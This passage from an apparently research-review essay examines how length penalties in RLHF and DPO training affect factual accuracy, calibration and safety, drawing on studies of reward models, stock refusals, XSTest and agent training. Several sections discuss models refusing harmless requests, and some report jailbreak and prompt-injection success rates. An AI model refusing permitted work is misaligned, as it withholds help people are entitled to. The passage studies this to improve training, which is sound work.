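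Letting answers get longer can also make them less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model, rewarding answers that met a rubric which put most of its weight on including particular content. Judges who didn't see the rubric rated the trained model's answers more complete than the starting model's, but lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. The study used only one training run.

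Comparing a single model's short and long answers is less informative. Models often write more when their uncertainty is high, so the long answers may contain more errors because the questions were harder. Shortening those answers wouldn't reduce the model's uncertainty about the facts.

### Accuracy when a prompt asks for brevity

Asking a model for a short answer can make it less accurate, even without further training. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, found that most models make more false claims when told to be concise. One reason may be that correcting a mistake in the question takes extra words. If someone asks why Australia moved its capital to Sydney, a one-sentence explanation is likely to accept the false premise. The model could reply just as briefly, "It didn't; the capital is Canberra," but it would have to reject the question instead of answering it.

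LLM judges scored these tests, so a preference for longer answers could have produced the same result. The researchers checked 50 judgments for prompts that asked for concision and 50 for prompts that didn't, and found three errors in each group. This makes a large difference in judge bias unlikely, but with only 50 judgments per group, the true error rate in either could be from about 1% to 17%.

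The result may differ for models trained, rather than instructed, to be brief. Training can in principle teach a model which words to leave out, whereas an instruction relies on how the model already shortens its answers. But the user can withdraw an instruction, while a model trained with a length penalty may be brief even when someone needs more detail.

"Factual accuracy" can mean precision (the share of an answer's claims that are true) or recall (the share of the relevant facts it includes), which Li, Wang and colleagues reward separately. If there are ten relevant facts, a long answer that gives eight of them and makes two false claims has 80% precision and 80% recall. A short answer that gives three of them and makes no false claims has 100% precision and 30% recall.

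A test of precision alone would show that brevity improved accuracy, even though readers who needed the omitted facts would be worse off. Li, Wang and colleagues found that training models with rewards based on FActScore, which measures how many claims are supported by evidence, consistently improved precision at the expense of recall. Their own method balanced the two best, but the separate effect of its length penalty is unknown.

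Each TriviaQA question asks for a single fact, so a wrong answer lowers both precision and recall. The lower accuracy there can't be explained by answers that say less but are right more often. In *Remembered as Brief*, by contrast, the measured loss was in recall, because the shortened medical answers left out critical items.

### Losses that a win rate can miss

Stated confidence is useful only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A win rate can't measure this, because each judgment compares two answers to a single question. In the GRPO experiment, AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65, so the models' confidence became a worse guide to which answers to trust.

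Raters may reward a model for leaving out its uncertainty. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people were less likely to detect factual errors in more assertive answers. If a length penalty leads a model to replace "I think it was 1912, but check" with "It was 1912", and the year is wrong, the second answer may still score higher because it is shorter and more definite. Answers that agree with the user may also score higher, since raters often prefer answers that match their own beliefs.

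Omissions from shorter answers are easy to overlook. A reader who doesn't know a fact won't notice that it's missing, and an LLM judge asked which answer is better may not check either one for completeness. A checklist of necessary facts or steps, written by someone who knows the subject, would reveal what was left out.

Averages can also hide a serious loss on a few prompts. Suppose a model trained with a length penalty removes padding on 95% of prompts and wins 55% of those comparisons. On the other 5%, it leaves out something essential and loses every comparison. Its overall win rate is 52%, which looks like a small improvement.

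Finally, the prompts in a chat benchmark may not test the ability that training damaged. The GRPO experiment trained on ordinary UltraFeedback requests, but the loss appeared on short factual questions. A developer who adds a length penalty can give the same kind of factual test to models trained with and without it, record their stated confidence, and repeat the comparison from a second starting model, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend. One training run per setting isn't enough, because their four runs at λ = 8 seem to have differed so much.

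## What shorter answers do to harmlessness

Park and colleagues trained their models on Anthropic's dialogues, which include harmlessness comparisons, but asked GPT-4 only which answer was more helpful. To test harmlessness directly, researchers would train the same model with several length penalties, then count the harmful requests it fulfils and the harmless ones it refuses. Neither Lamparth and colleagues nor Li, Lou and colleagues did this in their later experiments, so most of the evidence is indirect and concerns reward models, the wording of refusals and medical answers.

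### Refusals, warnings and harmful detail

A refusal can be a single sentence, so a length penalty favours it over almost any real answer. This helps when the request is harmful, but it can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests. Warnings and safer alternatives add length, so the penalty can strip them from the answers a model still gives. It can also remove harmful detail. If a model complies with a request for help with fraud, a two-line outline is usually less useful to the fraudster than a full plan. This protection is unreliable, because sometimes the dangerous part is one ingredient or one number.

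These effects can oppose each other on the same request. Suppose someone asks how to do a five-day water fast. The model could give instructions and say who shouldn't try it and which symptoms mean they should stop, give the instructions alone, or refuse. The table shows each answer's reward under different length penalties, with the highest in bold. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Answer | Tokens | No penalty | 0.2 per 100 tokens | 0.5 per 100 tokens | 1.2 per 100 tokens |
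|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with safety advice | 300 | **2.0** | **1.40** | 0.50 | −1.60 |
| Instructions alone | 120 | 1.4 | 1.16 | **0.80** | −0.04 |
| Refusal | 30 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | **0.14** |

The full answer scores highest when the length penalty is below 0.33 per 100 tokens. Between 0.33 and 1.0 the bare instructions score highest, and above 1.0 the refusal does. A developer who only counted refusals would not notice that the safety advice is gone at a penalty of 0.5.

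The penalty also shifts probability toward the bare answer before the crossover. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy is equally likely to give the full answer and the bare one, the optimal policy without a penalty is about 400 times as likely to give the full answer as the bare one. At a penalty of 0.3, it is only 1.8 times as likely.

R-DPO puts the same pressure on the model through the weights of the training pairs. With α = 0.01, a pair with a 30-token refusal and a 300-token answer starts with a weight of 0.94 if raters preferred the refusal because the answer was harmful. It starts with a weight of 0.06 if they preferred the answer because it was careful and the refusal was needless. The model therefore learns when to refuse much faster than it learns when to answer.

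### How reward models score refusals

The crossover points depend on how much reward a refusal gets, which varies greatly with the training data. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, its harmlessness comparisons, or both. One of their tests was XSTest, which contrasts unsafe requests with harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table shows how often the reward models scored the right kind of response higher.

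| Test | Harmlessness data | Helpfulness data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |

The harmlessness models gave refusals higher rewards than other answers almost regardless of the question. If such a model raised the refusal's reward in the fasting example from 0.5 to 1.5, the bare instructions would not score highest at any length penalty, and the refusal would overtake the full answer at a penalty of only 0.19. A harmlessness reward may also already favour short answers, as the one Singhal and colleagues trained did. A length penalty would then add to the pressure to refuse, whereas with a helpfulness reward it would counter the pressure to comply.

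Models trained on both kinds of data, which are the most relevant to a developer who wants one general assistant, preferred the refusal for only 42% of the dangerous requests. A length penalty might raise that figure, since a refusal is usually shorter than the answer it replaces, but for the same reason it would probably lower the models' 64% accuracy on harmless questions. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialised models', even when the ranking was right. A fixed penalty reverses a ranking more easily when the gap is small, so a penalty that is mild with a helpfulness reward could be too strong with a mixed one.

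The researchers trace part of the conflict to neurons that are highly active in both specialised models. About half of the neurons they identified for one objective were also identified for the other, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. When they copied these neurons' activity from each specialised model into the mixed models, the two sources tended to shift harmlessness results in opposite directions, but there was almost no such pattern for helpfulness. These results come from versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, so larger reward models may handle the conflict better.

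### What a short refusal teaches

Shortening a refusal doesn't seem to make it less safe. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on different kinds of safe response and tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. An LLM judge scored responses from 1 (safest) to 5. The model's refusals averaged 17 words after training on stock refusals and 71 words after training on explanations tailored to each request. The safety score was 1.09 in both cases.

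The judge's scores barely distinguished the refusals, because 96% of them got the safest score. Longer refusals scored slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.21 between length and harmfulness. Zhang and colleagues also gave the judge terse refusals and versions padded with empty words, and both got the safest score. So this judge evidently doesn't give refusals better scores for being long, but its scores can't show whether the longer refusals were more useful to the person asking.

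The wording of a refusal matters more than its length. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated typical refusals into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason for refusing. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, changing only which parts of the refusal they kept. Because reasons are longer than stock statements, they also tested a version with just the first sentence of the reason. The table shows how often each model then answered the harmless questions in XSTest:

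| Part kept in training | Mean characters | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement | 89 | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| First sentence of reason | 98 | 74% | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Whole reason | 361 | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Statement and reason | 457 | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |

The two shortest versions differ by only nine characters on average, yet the models trained on one-sentence reasons answered far more of the harmless questions. Cutting the reason from 361 characters to 98 made no consistent difference, so a refusal can lose most of its length without causing more wrongful refusals. But a length penalty penalizes "I can't help with that" and "Counterfeiting money is illegal" about equally, so it doesn't favor the more informative sentence. In every condition in the table, the models complied with at most 6% of the requests in two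 plainly harmful sets.

Stock statements seem to make models answer fewer harmless questions because the models learn to associate the statements with particular words. In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the statement only to refusals of requests that contained one chosen word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", Llama's rate of answering harmless questions containing it fell from 88% to 72%. Even the friendly opening "Thank you for asking!", added to every reason, lowered Llama's answering rate on XSTest from 71% to 44%. More data didn't help. With 2,048 harmful requests instead of 256, Llama trained on stock statements answered only 16% of the harmless questions, while the version trained on whole reasons answered 70%.

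A strong length penalty might push a model towards this kind of repeated phrase, because a stock refusal is about as short as a response can be. That is a guess, since these models learned by imitating examples rather than by maximising a reward. Training on stock statements also gave less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. Across four benchmarks, Llama complied with 25% of jailbreaks after training on stock statements and 20% after training on whole reasons. For Mistral, the figures were 27% and 15%. The comparison doesn't include the one-sentence reasons, so length could account for some of the difference.

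Zhang and colleagues found no such gain on XSTest. Their model wrongly refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts after training on stock refusals and 9.6% after training on tailored explanations, a difference of one prompt out of 250. They mixed 1,000 harmful requests with 9,000 ordinary ones, so refusals made up 10% of the training data, compared with 20% in Kim and Kim's main experiment. The two teams also counted refusals differently, because Kim and Kim included partial and overcautious answers. Stock refusals may do less harm when ordinary requests make up more of the training data.

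Zhang and colleagues did find a difference in how well refusals survive further training. After training on school mathematics problems, the model that had learned stock refusals went from refusing 61% of AdvBench requests to 16%, while the one that had learned tailored explanations went from 68% to 34%. Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new purpose, so this difference could matter a good deal. The tailored explanations were longer, more varied and closer to the model's usual way of writing, and they acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of these traits. Using Kim and Kim's one-sentence reasons would be a good way to do so.

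### Safety content in longer answers

Shortening a model's answer to a request can remove a warning or a dangerous instruction. The shortened medical answers in *Remembered as Brief* lost critical items, which is fairly direct evidence that warnings can be lost. If raters reliably rewarded safety, however, a reward model might learn to reward a warning more than it penalizes the added length.

*Preferred, Not Safer* gives some reason to doubt that preferred answers are safer, though less than its title suggests. Clinicians chose between two answers and also rated each for harmlessness. Across 5,162 votes, the chosen answer had the higher harmlessness rating in 54%, an equal rating in 42% and a lower one in only 4%. Clinicians therefore seldom chose the answer they considered less safe, but the many votes between equally rated answers gave no information about safety.

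The paper's claim that preferred models are less safe has weaker support. The paper compares whole models, which answered different sets of questions, and reports a correlation of −0.61 between a model's preference rank and its rate of harmlessness failures. But the figures it lists for twelve models give a correlation of about 0.1, practically no relationship.

Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did, with pseudo-R² values of 0.59 and 0.55. Completeness is partly a matter of safety, since a complete answer about ibuprofen includes the warning about ulcers, though *Preferred, Not Safer* groups it with length and clarity as a "surface" feature. A model with all the features reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. A penalty that cancelled the clinicians' whole preference for longer answers could therefore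 remove some of the credit they gave for safety.

Clinicians rated the longer medical answers less safe on average, giving failing harmlessness ratings to 50% of them and 23% of the short ones. The short answers included more refusals (5.1% against 1.6%), and the long ones more often told the reader to escalate, for instance by seeking urgent care (7.5% against 5.1%). All three differences would make sense if longer answers contain both more warnings and more that can go wrong. But harder cases probably also produced longer answers, as failures rose from 22% for short case descriptions to 37% for long ones. Both failure rates for answers are higher than the rate listed for any single model, so the paper must have calculated them in some other way. These rates can't show that shortening an answer would make it safer.

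Zhang and colleagues measured the usable detail in responses to deliberately harmful requests. A grader found fairly specific harmful content in 23.5% of responses after training on stock refusals and 20.8% after training on explanations. At a stricter threshold, the figures were 4.0% for stock refusals and 5.2% for explanations, a difference of about six responses. The grader found no usable detail in any of the 352 explanatory refusals, but it had also classed them as refusals. The researchers capped every response at 100 tokens, so the test is weak evidence of how harmful a long compliant answer would be.

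Some harmfulness scores will also improve almost automatically when answers get shorter. The StrongREJECT score, for example, is zero for a refusal, and otherwise rises with how convincing and how specific the response is, each on a scale from 1 to 5:

$$\frac{(\text{convincing} - 1) + (\text{specific} - 1)}{8}$$

If a length penalty lowers a response's specificity from 5 to 2 but leaves its convincingness at 4, the score falls from 0.88 to 0.50. This is a real improvement if the person needed the missing details to cause harm, but not if the remaining sentence contains the one fact they lacked.

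### Protecting safety under a length penalty

Penalizing length only above a threshold would protect many warnings. In the fasting example, a threshold of 400 tokens leaves all three responses unpenalized, so the full answer scores highest however steep the penalty is above it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of threshold to train agents, models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Its method, MOSAIC, lets the agent write out a safety check before acting and makes refusal one of the actions the agent can choose.

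For each task, the agent makes four attempts, and an LLM judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. An attempt gets one point for each of the other three it beats and up to two points for correct formatting. The length penalty is zero for the first 400 tokens of a turn and one point for every 400 after that. A 100-token safety check therefore lowers the score by a quarter of a point in a turn already past 400 tokens, but not at all in a short turn. Since the agent decides when to write a check, the penalty gives it some reason to skip one in long turns, where the task may be most complicated. But losing a single comparison forfeits a full point, so the agent still scores higher by writing the check if it changes the judge's verdict.

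The table compares three models before and after this training. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. The attacks here are direct, meaning the attacker puts the instructions in the user's prompt.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks refused | 74% → 87% | 86% → 89% | 94% → 88% |
| Harmless tasks refused | 13% → 15% | 13% → 23% | 43% → 19% |
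| Direct injections that succeeded | 55% → 42% | 46% → 29% | 19% → 28% |
| Harmless tasks completed (separate benchmark) | 90% → 84% | 44% → 85% | 78% → 91% |

The two Qwen models became more cautious, while Phi-4, which had been refusing almost half of the harmless tasks, became less cautious and easier to attack. A penalty that favoured refusals should have raised them in all three models, so there is no sign here that such an effect dominated the training. A length penalty with a threshold can be part of training that improves safety in some models, but this comparison can't separate the penalty's effect from those of the safety checks and the judge, because all three were introduced together. Testing whether the threshold has any protective effect would require training the same agents with no penalty and with a penalty that starts at the first token.

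A separate safety constraint keeps the length penalty out of the measure of harm. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier method, Safe RLHF, that uses one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, and trains the policy to be helpful while keeping harm within a limit. A developer could subtract the length penalty from the helpfulness score and leave the harm limit unchanged. However, a model that refuses everything would stay within any such limit, so the developer would also need a limit on wrongful refusals. The harm model must also account for omissions, or it will score the bare fasting instructions as no more harmful than the full answer.

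Zhang and colleagues used the helpfulness and cost models from Safe RLHF to choose pairs for DPO. They sampled 50 answers to each prompt and, among the safe ones, preferred the answer with the lowest product of helpfulness and cost. Safe answers mostly have negative costs. An answer with a helpfulness of 2 and a cost of −2 has a product of −4, so it is preferred to a terse refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2 and a cost of −3, which has a product of −0.6.

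On AdvBench, 3.5% of Vicuna-7B's responses were harmful after training on these pairs, compared with 7.6% after training on the dataset's own pairs. The rule against terse refusals may not be the reason for the difference. In a separate comparison with Alpaca-7B, 11.9% of responses were harmful when the safe answer was chosen at random and 13.3% when it was chosen by the rule. After further fine-tuning, both rates were about 61%. These experiments had no length penalty, so they don't show whether the rule could offset the effect of one.

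Developers could also exempt safety-relevant prompts from the penalty, though neither of these teams tried this. The closest tested method is the reward model of Bu and colleagues, which adjusts the weight given to length for each prompt, but they judged it by its agreement with raters and by the quality of ordinary answers. An exemption needs a classifier to identify the prompts, and one that relies on alarming words would repeat the mistake that Kim and Kim found in stock refusals. It would exempt the question about killing a Python process and miss the one about taking ibuprofen for a headache.
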